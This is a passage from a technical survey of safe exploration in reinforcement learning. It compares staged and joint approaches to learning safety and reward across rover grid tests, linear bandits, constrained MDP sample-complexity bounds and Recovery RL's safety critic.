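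Wachi and Sui ran their Mars test on a grid of 40 by 30 cells and counted any slope above 25° as unsafe. They assigned each cell a random reward that varied smoothly across the terrain. One of the algorithms they compared against was SafeExpOpt-MDP, which Wachi, Sui and two colleagues had published in 2018. It pursues reward while it explores, and decides where to go by comparing the value of plans in the optimistic and pessimistic sets. The scores below are fractions of the reward earned by an agent given the safety and reward of every cell from the start.

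| Method | Order of learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | Safety, practical early stop, then reward | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | Safety, early stop, then reward | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | Reward during safety exploration | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP | Full safety phase, then reward | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | Safety only | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action. All of them certify cells as safe before entering them, so the test compares how well they use the certified cells and provides little evidence about which order of learning is safer.

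Scores are based on total reward over the whole episode, so a long first phase lowers a method's score even if its final policy is excellent. If the rover earns at SafeMDP's rate of 0.34 while exploring and at the full rate of 1 afterwards, the pure two-phase method's score of 0.49 implies, roughly, that it spent about three quarters of the episode exploring. Under the same assumptions, ES² cut exploration to about a third.

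Wachi and Sui also ran a test on a synthetic grid of 20 by 20 cells, tracking the average reward over the latest 50 steps. The two-phase method reached the optimal reward after it switched phases, but SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes stayed stuck at a local optimum because it had not expanded the safe region enough. Pursuing reward from the start thus earned more than the full two-phase method on Mars, where early reward counted, but less on the synthetic grid in the long run. Total reward over the episode is the better measure for a rover with a short mission, while the final policy matters more for a robot that trains once and then works for years.

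ES² makes a better case for learning safety first than the pure method does, because it did well on the episode total and has a guarantee for the final policy. The evidence is still thin, since the Mars scores come from one piece of terrain, with no measure of how much they would vary on others.

### Checking safety only for proposed decisions

GoOSE investigates safety only for decisions that a reward optimizer has proposed, so it has no mapping phase to end early. The optimizer chooses from the optimistic safe set. If its proposal is not yet certified, GoOSE ranks the uncertified states by how much they would help, for example by the estimated cost of the path from each of them to the proposed one. It picks the highest-ranked states that a measurement inside the certified set might certify, then measures at the most uncertain point that could certify them.

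Turchetta and colleagues prove a bound on the number of safety measurements GoOSE needs, and it has the same form as SafeMDP's. In the worst case, GoOSE may therefore need as many measurements as full exploration, but only if the optimizer keeps proposing decisions that require it to explore everything.

The first tests were bandit problems, in which one choice does not affect the next. GoOSE's average regret fell faster than SafeOpt's or StageOpt's on 40 random functions of one variable and 10 functions of two. The gap was larger with two variables because the safe region then has a longer boundary for the other algorithms to explore. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no percentage of samples saved.

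The choice of functions probably helped GoOSE. For simplicity, the researchers used the same function for reward and safety, so the points with the highest reward were also the safest, and studying the boundary of the safe region was often unnecessary. In the cisplatin–cabazitaxel trial, by contrast, the best acceptable dose is assumed to lie on the boundary. An algorithm that investigates only promising doses would still do much of its work there, so it would save less work.

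On grid worlds the task was to find a safe path to a fixed goal. Across 800 random maps, GoOSE needed 2.5 times fewer samples than SafeMDP to find its first path. The researchers then set 64 path problems on maps of 16 places on Mars. These are the results as percentages of SafeMDP's figures:

| | GoOSE | SafeExpOpt-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Samples to the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Travel cost of exploration | 12.7% | 0.7% |
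| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

SafeMDP ignores the goal, so it is an easy baseline to beat here. GoOSE and SafeExpOpt-MDP, which both use the goal, differ much less in the number of samples they take. SafeExpOpt-MDP also drove far less, because it minimizes travel as it explores, while GoOSE chooses its measurements for the information they give. If driving takes a lot of time or energy and measuring a slope takes little, SafeExpOpt-MDP's result may be the more useful one. But it is not guaranteed to find a path, even when one exists. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that GoOSE could account for travel by giving distant places lower priority. The tests do not include ES², which appeared a year later, so they don't show whether checking proposals one by one saves more than ending the first phase early.

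König, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization*, tuned the controller of a rotating machine axis with GoOSE and with constrained Bayesian optimization. The latter learns about reward and constraints together and does not certify settings as safe before trying them, so it may find out only afterwards that a setting broke a limit. Over ten runs, both methods reached the same tracking accuracy. GoOSE took 35.5 iterations to converge and recorded no violations, while constrained Bayesian optimization took 18 iterations and recorded five violations, some of them severe. Certification roughly doubled the number of trials, which is a modest drawback if a violation can damage the machine.

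*Transductive Active Learning*, a later paper, also links learning about safety to reward. Its algorithm identifies the points that could be both safe and optimal, then takes the safe measurement that most reduces its uncertainty about them. It measures other points only if they give information about this group. On two synthetic problems and a simulated quadcopter, the algorithm did at least as well as SafeOpt.

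### A faster estimator and a full first phase

Standard Gaussian process methods need time that grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the data makes them about eight times slower. This is a problem for a rover with a small onboard computer. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with an estimator that averages the measurements taken within a fixed distance of each cell. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, stores running sums for every cell and updates only those near a new measurement, so each update takes the same time however many measurements came before.

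CoLSAFE-MDP explores until the interval at every certified cell is narrow enough and only then plans for reward, with no early stop based on reward. Its safety guarantee needs the Lipschitz constant $L$ but no norm bound. Because the estimator averages measurements up to a distance $\lambda$ away, it can be wrong by up to $L\lambda$ however many measurements the rover takes. In the tests, with $L = 0.08$, $\lambda = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, this error keeps the guaranteed bound on the gap in total reward from falling below 16, on a scale where earning 1 per step forever is worth 100.

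The researchers compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP using ES² on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes above 29° were unsafe. They reported 1,979 certified states for CoLSAFE-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP. CoLSAFE-MDP's final policy earned a mean reward of 0.981, compared with 0.567 for SNO-MDP. Its exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 seconds. SNO-MDP violated the safety limit once, and CoLSAFE-MDP never did.

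The count of certified states needs caution. A 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, and about a sixth of them are unsafe in this case, so 1,979 cannot be the number of distinct safe cells on one map. The paper does not explain the figure. ES² is also meant to certify fewer states, since it stops exploring once more safe ground would not raise the reward.

The gap in reward is harder to explain, because ES² should stop only when little reward remains outside the area already certified as safe. One possible cause is poorly chosen settings. Murali and colleagues had to use different settings from the published ones to reproduce SNO-MDP's results, and they kept the settings from a synthetic grid when they moved to the Mars map. The violation shows that SNO-MDP certified an unsafe cell, so its model of safety was wrong somewhere on this terrain. The reward intervals that decide when ES² stops may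 have been wrong as well. On the synthetic grid, where neither algorithm violated the limit, both reached similar rewards.

Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs more iterations than SNO-MDP. It takes less computing time but more samples, and on a real rover each sample may require a drive. Faster updates therefore reduce the computation needed for a full safety phase, but they don't make the phase easier to carry out on a rover.

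### Known moves and small maps

SafeMDP, SNO-MDP, GoOSE and CoLSAFE-MDP all assume that the agent knows where each move leads and that every move succeeds. A rover that skids on sand breaks this assumption. It may slide into a cell it didn't choose to enter, and the planned way back may no longer exist.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to moves with random outcomes. The robot may move only if every place it might end up is safe and allows a safe return. It must still know the probability of each outcome in advance. For continuous spaces, the method uses approximations. If the robot finds no safe way forward, the method can accept more risk by shrinking the confidence intervals 1% at a time, down to a set minimum, until more states qualify as safe. In the version for several movable objects, the robot also loses the guarantee of a safe way back,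 because an object may move into the return path.

The algorithms also share a limit on size, because they keep lists of individual states and check routes between them. This is practical for the 1,200 cells of Wachi and Sui's Mars map or the 22,500 cells of the largest map in the GoOSE tests, but a robot arm with seven joints and only ten positions per joint has ten million configurations. A coarser grid has longer steps, and the safety inequality is harder to satisfy over longer distances. A finer grid worsens GoOSE's sample bound, according to *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025). To use GoOSE on a real machine, König and colleagues stopped computing the full optimistic set and replaced the Lipschitz constant with estimates from the data.

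## Bandits and constrained decision processes: what the proofs say about sample cost

The stimulation test used one patient and the rover test used a few maps, so luck may explain part of any difference between the methods. A proof, by contrast, covers every problem that meets its assumptions. Theorists have studied the order of learning in a simple problem called the linear bandit. In each round the learner picks an action, which is a list of $d$ numbers such as the doses of $d$ drugs, and its choice does not affect later rounds. The expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights the learner does not know.

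Without a safety constraint, the best possible regret over $T$ rounds grows as √T, up to constants and logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero as $T$ increases. A constraint could slow this down, because the best action may be one the learner cannot yet show to be safe.

### Safe-LUCB

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, proposed an algorithm that explores first and optimizes later. In their version each action $x$ has an expected loss $\mu^\top x$, where $\mu$ is the unknown list of weights, and an action is safe if

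$$\mu^\top B x \le c.$$

The learner is given the matrix $B$ and the limit $c$. After each action it receives a noisy loss but no measurement of the constraint's left-hand side, so it must infer which actions are safe from its estimate of $\mu$.

Safe-LUCB's first phase lasts $T'$ rounds. The learner knows an upper bound $M$ on the length of $\mu$, so any action with $\|Bx\| \le c/M$ is safe whatever $\mu$ is. It picks actions at random from this small set. In the second phase, it estimates $\mu$ from all the losses so far and forms a confidence set, a region that contains the true $\mu$ with high probability. It certifies an action as safe if the action would be safe for every $\mu$ in that region, then takes the certified action whose loss could be lowest. StageOpt uses the same optimistic rule in its second phase, but in Safe-LUCB the certified set can still grow while the learner optimizes.

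Early on, the best safe action $x^*$ may lie outside the certified set. Amani and colleagues call the resulting loss the regret of safety, and it depends on the safety gap

$$\Delta = c - \mu^\top B x^*,$$

which is the slack that the best safe action leaves in the constraint. After $T'$ rounds of random exploration, the error in the learner's estimate is about $1/\sqrt{T'}$. Once the error is well below $\Delta$, the learner can certify $x^*$, and this takes about $1/\Delta^2$ rounds. From then on Safe-LUCB does as well as an algorithm without a constraint, and its total regret is of order √T. To set the length of the first phase, the designers must know $\Delta$ or at least a positive lower bound on it.

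If $\Delta$ is zero or unknown, the proven regret rises to order $T^{2/3}$.

### Where T^(2/3) comes from

Without slack, the best action lies exactly on the boundary of the safe set, and no finite amount of exploration can certify it. The learner has to stop short of the boundary by a margin proportional to its error, about $1/\sqrt{T'}$. Because the loss is linear in the action, the learner gives up about that much in every later round, or about $T/\sqrt{T'}$ in all. The exploration phase itself costs about $T'$, since random actions are usually poor ones. Leaving out constants,

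$$R(T') \approx T' + \frac{T}{\sqrt{T'}}.$$

The first term grows with $T'$ and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$1 = \frac{T}{2\,(T')^{3/2}}, \quad \text{so} \quad T' = \left(\frac{T}{2}\right)^{2/3},$$

and at this length both terms are of order $T^{2/3}$.

For $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. A learner that explores for 10,000 rounds loses about 10,000 during exploration and another 1,000,000/100 = 10,000 afterward. If it explores for only 1,000 rounds, the later loss is about 32,000, and if it explores for 100,000 rounds, the loss from exploration alone is 100,000. The ratio of $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$ grows slowly, from 10 at a million rounds to about 32 at a billion.

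A small gap does not reduce exploration much. By the same rough arithmetic, a gap of 0.1 requires 100 rounds of exploration, but a gap of 0.01 requires 10,000, as many as a gap of zero. The cisplatin–cabazitaxel trial would be a zero-gap problem, since its designers assume that the best acceptable dose lies on the boundary.

The $T^{2/3}$ rate may also overstate the loss. Safe-LUCB keeps learning about $\mu$ in its second phase, but the proof uses only first-phase data to measure the accuracy of the certified set. Later actions depend on one another, so it is hard to show how much their data improves that accuracy. Amani and colleagues leave open whether the rate can be improved, and they prove no lower bound that would rule out an improvement.

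Simulations of Safe-LUCB suggest that some early exploration is necessary. On one problem, the algorithm had much higher regret without its first phase. A variant estimates the safety gap as it explores and ends the phase once it has explored enough for that gap, much as ES² does for the rover. This variant has no regret analysis of its own, but it did better than the fixed-length phase in a test where the gap was positive and unknown.

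### Methods without a separate phase

Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, dropped the exploration phase and proved regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, whether or not the best action has slack. In each round, Thompson sampling explores by adding a random disturbance to the learner's estimate of the reward weights, then taking the action that would be best if the disturbed estimate were true. The safe version, Safe-LTS, chooses only from the certified safe set.

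The proof uses the fact that doing nothing is a possible action and is safe. Because of this, even when the certified set does not contain the best action $x^*$, it contains a scaled-down copy, $\alpha x^*$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The more uncertain the learner is in the direction of $x^*$, the more the copy has to shrink, but the random disturbance in that direction also grows in proportion. Increasing the disturbance by a constant factor is therefore enough for the learner to overestimate the copy's reward, fairly often, by as much as the reward lost by shrinking. The learner thus keeps trying promising actions near the edge of the certified set, and the set grows there. The constant factor is larger when the safety limit is tighter.

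Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, reach a similar rate without random disturbances. Their algorithm, OPLB, uses the highest plausible reward and the highest plausible cost of each policy. It runs the policy with the best optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit $\tau$. The regret is of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt{T}}{\tau - c_0},$$

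where $c_0$ is the cost of an action that the designers already know to be safe. If they know the action but not its cost, the learner first plays it for a while to estimate how much slack it has.

OPLB has an easier constraint than the other two algorithms because the limit applies to the expected cost of a randomized policy, not to the cost of each action. In the paper's simulations, the learner had four actions with average rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and average costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. If a limit of 0.1 applied to each action, only the first would be allowed, and the average reward would be 0.1. A policy that picks the first or fourth action with equal probability has an expected cost of 0.1 and an expected reward of 0.4.

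*An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) proves that a multiplier method can also achieve regret of order √T. The method may violate the constraint during an initial stretch whose length does not depend on $T$, but not afterward. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) extends √T regret to problems where reward and cost need not be linear, provided the learner knows a safe policy and the safety gap is positive.

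Removing the exploration phase does not by itself produce a good joint method. Moradipari and colleagues tested a version of the optimistic rule that skips this phase and takes only certified actions. Its regret was generally poor because optimism about reward did not expand the certified set enough. Safe-UCB had the same weakness in the SafeOpt tests. When they made the algorithm more optimistic, it beat Safe-LTS on many problems but did badly on others. Safe-LTS still explores more than an unconstrained learner, but it spreads the extra exploration over the whole run.

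### What the learner gets to measure

Going from $T^{2/3}$ to √T looks like a clear gain for joint learning, but the newer algorithms also receive information that Safe-LUCB does not.

| | Safe-LUCB | Safe-LTS | OPLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate exploration phase | Yes | No | No, if the cost of the safe action is known |
| Measurement of the constraint | None | Noisy, every round | Noisy, every round |
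| Limit applies to | Each action | Each action | Expected cost of the policy |
| Order of regret in $T$ | √T with a known positive gap, otherwise $T^{2/3}$ | √T | √T |

A separate phase for learning safety can be much more useful when the learner gets no safety measurements. Suppose an action has two components and $B$ swaps them. The action (1, 0) then has an expected loss of $\mu_1$, while its safety depends on $\mu_2$. The learner can take this action a thousand times and learn its loss precisely, but learn nothing about its safety. To find out whether it is safe, the learner must take other actions, perhaps bad ones. With a noisy safety measurement after each round, the learner gets information about an action's safety every time it takes that action, so it can learn about safety while it pursues reward.

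Moradipari and colleagues state that their proof does not in general give √T regret on Safe-LUCB's problem, and Pacchiano and colleagues say the same of OPLB. Most of the apparent gain therefore can't be attributed to the order of learning.

A fair comparison is possible in one special case, where $B$ leaves the action unchanged. The constraint then applies to the reward itself, so each observed reward is also a safety measurement and both algorithms receive the same feedback. Moradipari and colleagues prove a $\sqrt{T}$ bound for Safe-LTS in this case, including for problems without slack, where the Safe-LUCB theorem gives only $T^{2/3}$. This is evidence for the joint method, but the comparison is between two upper bounds, and the one for Safe-LUCB may be loose. They add that they see no obvious way to get $\sqrt{T}$ from the Safe-LUCB proof, even if the learner receives safety measurements.

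### Learning the dynamics before the reward

In a CMDP, the learner also has to find out where its actions lead. One staged approach learns these dynamics first and leaves both reward and constraint until later. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for the first stage. For each state and time step in turn, the agent sets a reward only for reaching that state at that step, and uses an existing algorithm to find policies that get there. It then collects data by running policies chosen at random from those it has found. From those data it can compute a nearly optimal policy for any reward function supplied afterwards.

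Preparing for every possible reward takes more episodes than learning with a known reward. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $\epsilon$ the permitted shortfall in reward. Jin and colleagues prove that reward-free exploration needs at least about $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case, while an agent that knows the reward from the start needs about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$. With 100 states, reward-free exploration therefore takes about 100 times as many episodes.

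Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to constrained problems, where most of this extra cost disappears. A constrained problem with $d$ measured quantities, such as energy use and collisions, only requires good policies for weighted sums of those quantities. Their method needs of order

$$\frac{\min\{d, S\}\, H^4 S A}{\epsilon^2}$$

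episodes, so with few constraints the number of states enters only once.

After exploring, the method starts with a set of weights and uses the data it has collected to compute the best policy for the weighted sum. It runs this policy for one episode to measure how far the totals are from satisfying the constraints, then shifts the weights to reduce the largest failures. After repeating these steps many times, it returns a random mixture of all the policies it computed. The weights serve as Lagrange multipliers, but the method searches for them mostly on stored data, so a bad intermediate policy uses one episode instead of a whole round of training.

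The staged bound is higher by a factor of $H$, the number of steps in an episode, than the best bound Miryoosefi and Jin list for a method without reward-free exploration. With 50-step episodes, it is 50 times as high. Both are upper bounds, so the difference may come from the proofs rather than the methods.

The exploration phase ignores cost, so this approach does not learn safety first. It has to visit dangerous states as thoroughly as useful ones because it has no information to tell them apart. A robot exploring this way would fall down the stairs many times while learning where they lead. Even the final policy may exceed the constraint by up to $\epsilon$. The approach suits a simulator, where engineers can reuse one dataset each time they change the reward or the limits.

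### Exploring within the limit

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, make the first phase safe as well. With high probability, every policy their agent runs while exploring keeps its expected cost within the limit. The guarantee has three conditions. The designers must supply a baseline policy whose cost is below the limit by a known margin $\kappa$. The agent must know the cost function, so it only has to learn the dynamics. In both phases, the safest possible policy must have a cost clearly below the limit.

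The agent first runs only the baseline until it can predict the baseline's cost well. It then considers every policy whose predicted cost, plus an allowance for error, is within the limit. It runs the one whose predictions are most uncertain, updates its model and repeats. Exploration ends when even that policy has little uncertainty left. The agent can then plan for any reward, and for a different safety constraint too.

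On a scale where the total reward and total cost of an episode lie between 0 and 1, exploration without any constraint takes of order $HS^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes. With safe exploration, the bound becomes

$$\frac{HS^2A}{\zeta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right),$$

where $\zeta$ is the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest policy. The title's "nearly no additional" samples is accurate if one treats $\zeta$ and $\kappa$ as constants. In practice they may matter a great deal. If $\zeta$ is 0.5, the main term is 4 times as large as without a constraint, and if $\zeta$ is 0.1, it is 100 times as large. A new constraint in the planning phase with equally little slack multiplies the main term by another 100.

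Because the limit applies to expected cost, an agent can learn about dangerous behaviour while staying "safe". Suppose the limit is 0.1, the baseline has no cost, and some dangerous policy has a cost of 1. An agent that follows the dangerous policy with probability 0.1 in each episode, and the baseline otherwise, has an expected cost of 0.1, which the limit allows. The proof by Huang and colleagues depends on such mixtures. The agent's uncertainty about a mixture is at least a fixed share of its uncertainty about the dangerous policy in it, so an agent that is sure about every permitted policy can't be very unsure about any other.

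An agent that must be safe at every step has no such option. A rover must never drive off a cliff, even in one run out of ten, and some parts of its map remain permanently unknown. The result therefore applies to harms that people are willing to average, such as power use in a mobile network, one of the paper's examples. It offers little reassurance about autonomous driving, the paper's other example.

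### Joint algorithms with zero or bounded violation

Before 2021, joint algorithms for CMDPs with unknown dynamics achieved regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, but their total constraint violation grew at the same rate. An earlier algorithm avoided violations entirely, but it required known dynamics and had regret of order $T^{3/4}$. Liu and colleagues obtained regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ with zero violation when the algorithm is given a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost $c_0$ is below the limit $\tau$.

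Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, adds a bonus to the estimated reward of any action it has rarely tried, and adds a smaller amount, at most a fifth of the bonus, to the estimated cost. In each episode it runs the policy with the highest inflated reward among those whose inflated cost is within the limit. Its regret is of order

$$\frac{H^3}{\tau - c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK},$$

plus a term that does not grow with $K$ apart from logarithms.

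The learner can run the known safe policy in its first episodes, when its cost estimates are so inflated that every policy may appear unsafe, even that one. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) also assumes a known safe policy and gives the same reason, that a learner without one could violate the constraint as soon as it acts. OptPess-LP runs only the known policy until that policy's inflated cost falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and $\tau$. After that, other policies close to it also pass the safety test.

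The joint algorithm thus has a short safety phase of its own. Liu and colleagues bound its length by about $H^4S^3A/(\tau-c_0)^2$ episodes when the margin is below 1, so halving the margin quadruples the bound. The phase barely lengthens as the total number of episodes grows, unlike the first phase of Safe-LUCB in the case without slack.

The proof also uses the known safe policy. If the optimal policy's inflated cost is too high, the learner can't run it yet, but it can run a mixture of the optimal and safe policies. With a large enough bonus for uncertain rewards, the mixture's estimated reward is at least the optimal policy's true reward. The required bonus grows as the margin $\tau - c_0$ shrinks, so the margin appears in the regret bound. Pacchiano and colleagues use the same argument for OPLB.

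A second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for designers who know that a strictly safe policy with cost $c_0$ exists but don't know the policy itself. It uses a Lagrange multiplier and a limit slightly stricter than the real one, which it relaxes toward the real limit as its estimates improve. The regret is again of order √K, and the total violation stays below a bound that does not depend on $K$. That total lets episodes under the limit offset episodes over it, which Müller and colleagues criticize. The algorithm violates the constraint in its first episodes, so it would suit a simulator better than a machine that can break.

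Regret bounds can be converted into sample counts, which allows a rough comparison with staged methods. Ignoring other factors, the average loss per episode of OptPess-LP falls below $\epsilon$ after a number of episodes proportional to $S^3A/\epsilon^2$. The safe exploration method of Huang and colleagues needs a number proportional to $S^2A/\epsilon^2$, so the staged method has the better bound when there are many states, even though it prepares for any reward. But its agent knows the cost function in advance, and its bound does not count the reward collected during exploration. The $S^3$ may also be an artefact of the proof, since later bounds for CMDPs grow only in proportion to $S$.

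All of these CMDP results limit an expected total. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, require every single step to be safe, as the rover algorithms do, but allow moves with random outcomes. Their learner doesn't know the probabilities of those outcomes, though it must know which states each action could lead to. It works backwards from the last step to find actions that can't end in an unsafe state later on. Its regret is of order

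$$\frac{dH^3\sqrt{dK}}{\Delta_c},$$

where $d$ is now the number of features that describe a move and $\Delta_c$ is a parameter related to the safety margin. The learner starts with a phase of pure exploration inside a set of moves that the designers know to be safe, an idea the paper takes from Safe-LUCB, and then learns about reward and safety together. Strict safety at each step is therefore compatible with √K regret, but only with this prior knowledge and a linear model of the environment.

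### Lower bounds and the cost of strict feasibility

A lower bound holds for every algorithm, so it applies to staged and joint methods alike. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) proves that the sum of regret and constraint violation must be at least of order √T in the worst case. The proof uses two nearly identical problems, with one choice that satisfies the constraint in the first problem but violates it in the second. A learner that cannot yet tell the problems apart either avoids that choice and loses reward in the first, or makes it and violates the constraint in the second.

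Small safety margins also have an unavoidable cost. For a bandit with $n$ separate options, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that regret must be at least of order

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{nT},\; \frac{1}{(\tau - c_0)^2}\right\}.$$

With a margin of 0.01, the second term is 10,000, ignoring constants, and it exceeds $\sqrt{T}$ until $T$ reaches 100 million. Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same inverse-square form for their problem. In both papers, the upper bound multiplies the square-root term by a factor that depends on the margin, while the lower bound includes the margin only in a separate term. It therefore remains uncertain how much a small margin hurts performance over a long run.

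For CMDPs, the number of samples depends heavily on how exactly the final policy must meet the constraint. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may exceed the limit by a small amount $\epsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the limit at all. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives these rates for a learner that must act in the environment to collect its data:

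| Requirement on the final policy | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ |
| Strict feasibility | $SAH^5/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |

Here $\zeta$ is again the slack of the safest policy, but on a scale where an episode's total cost can reach $H$. Both rates match known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. The relaxed rate is the same as for an unconstrained problem, so adding a constraint requires almost no extra samples if small violations are acceptable. It is also lower by a factor of $H$ than Miryoosefi and Jin's bound for a single constraint, which is also for the relaxed setting.

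Strict feasibility adds a factor of $(H/\zeta)^2$ because the learner must aim below the limit by some amount $a$ to be sure of meeting it despite errors in its estimates. It can mix in the safest policy with a probability of about $a/\zeta$, which loses at most $Ha/\zeta$ in reward. To keep that loss below $\epsilon$, $a$ can be at most $\epsilon\zeta/H$, so the learner must estimate costs to that accuracy instead of $\epsilon$. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, which gives the factor. If the safest policy's slack $\zeta$ is 10% of the largest possible cost $H$, strict feasibility takes 100 times as many episodes as relaxed feasibility, and if it is 1%, 10,000 times as many.

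*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) had already proved matching upper and lower bounds with the same $1/\zeta^2$ factor for a learner that can sample any state and action, as in a simulator it can reset to any point. The 2026 result shows that, up to logarithmic factors, the strict problem needs no more samples when the learner has to move through the environment instead. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has a $1/\zeta^2$ factor in its upper bound for tasks that continue without episodes, and its algorithm achieves that bound by tightening the constraint in the same way. Learning safety first can't remove the factor, since the lower bound holds for any algorithm that must return a strictly feasible policy.

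## Robot learning: Recovery RL against joint constrained methods

The sample bounds for decision processes grow with the number of states, and a robot that works from camera images has far too many states to list. Roboticists therefore often replace the certified safe set with a neural network that estimates how dangerous each action is. The estimate has no guarantee, but the network can learn it from images, and it doesn't require knowing in advance where each action leads. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained such a network on examples of accidents before the robot began its task, and compared this approach with methods that combine reward and safety in one objective.

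### The safety critic

A safety critic takes a state and an action and estimates the probability of a later violation, with distant violations counting for less. For a policy $\pi$, the true value satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\right],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the state $s_t$ violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. The factor $(1-c_t)$ stops the count at the first violation, because the episode ends there. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the equation on recorded steps. A crash first raises the estimate for the action just before it, then for the action before that, and so on back along the path.

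In one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues set $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ to 0.8 and treated an action as dangerous if the critic's estimate of its risk exceeded 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen five steps away has a value of $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, which is over the threshold, while one six steps away has a value of 0.26. If the chance of a collision is only 50%, an accurate critic's estimate exceeds the threshold two steps ahead but not three.

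### Two policies with separate goals

Recovery RL starts with offline data, which the robot collects before it works on the task. In the navigation tasks, a simple program repeatedly drove the robot into the nearest obstacle. One of these datasets had 8,000 steps, 455 of them in states that violated the constraint. The researchers used the data to pretrain the safety critic and a recovery policy, which picks actions with a low estimated risk.

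A separate task policy then learns from reward alone. At each step it proposes an action, and the robot carries it out if the critic's estimate is within the threshold. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action. The critic and both policies keep learning from the robot's experience. Recovery RL is therefore only partly staged, because safety learning starts first but continues during reward learning.

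The system relabels each step with the action the task policy proposed, even if the robot did something else. Suppose the task policy proposes driving at a wall and the recovery policy backs away. If the system recorded "back away" and the poor reward that followed, the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might keep making it. With relabelling, it learns that proposing to drive at the wall leaves the robot further from its goal. In a test without relabelling, Recovery RL rarely completed the task.

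### The joint rivals

The study compared Recovery RL with five methods that train a single policy for both reward and safety. Lagrangian relaxation penalizes estimated risk above the threshold and adjusts the penalty's multiplier during training. RCPO also adjusts a multiplier, but subtracts the estimated risk from the reward at every step. RSPO starts with a large multiplier and lowers it to zero on a fixed schedule. The reward penalty method deducts a constant from the reward for each violation and uses no critic.

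The fifth method, SQRL, from *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), is partly staged. The robot first practises an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm, and trains a safety critic there. On the harder task, the policy optimizes a Lagrangian objective that includes the critic's risk estimate. The system also samples several actions and discards those above the risk threshold, or takes the least risky one if none pass. A simulated four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to walk at 0.4. It fell in about 5% of episodes while learning the faster gait, and a robot with the same practice but no critic fell about three times as often.

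### Why the cost oscillates around its limit

Lagrange multipliers lag behind the cost because they depend on the sum of past violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identify this as integral control, a standard engineering technique that tends to oscillate if poorly tuned. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost of successive policies is 25, 35, 45, 35 and 25. The multiplier grows while the cost is above 25, so it peaks when the cost returns to the limit. The large penalty then pushes the cost well below 25. The multiplier starts to shrink only once the cost is below the limit, and the policy stays too cautious until the accumulated slack cancels the earlier excess. Then the cost rises again. The multiplier runs a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, a lag that Stooke and colleagues observed in a simulated four-legged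 robot.

The usual convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which allows many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that old cost estimates can add to the delay. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using a network to compute a separate multiplier for each state makes the oscillation worse. The network may also penalize safe places near hazards.

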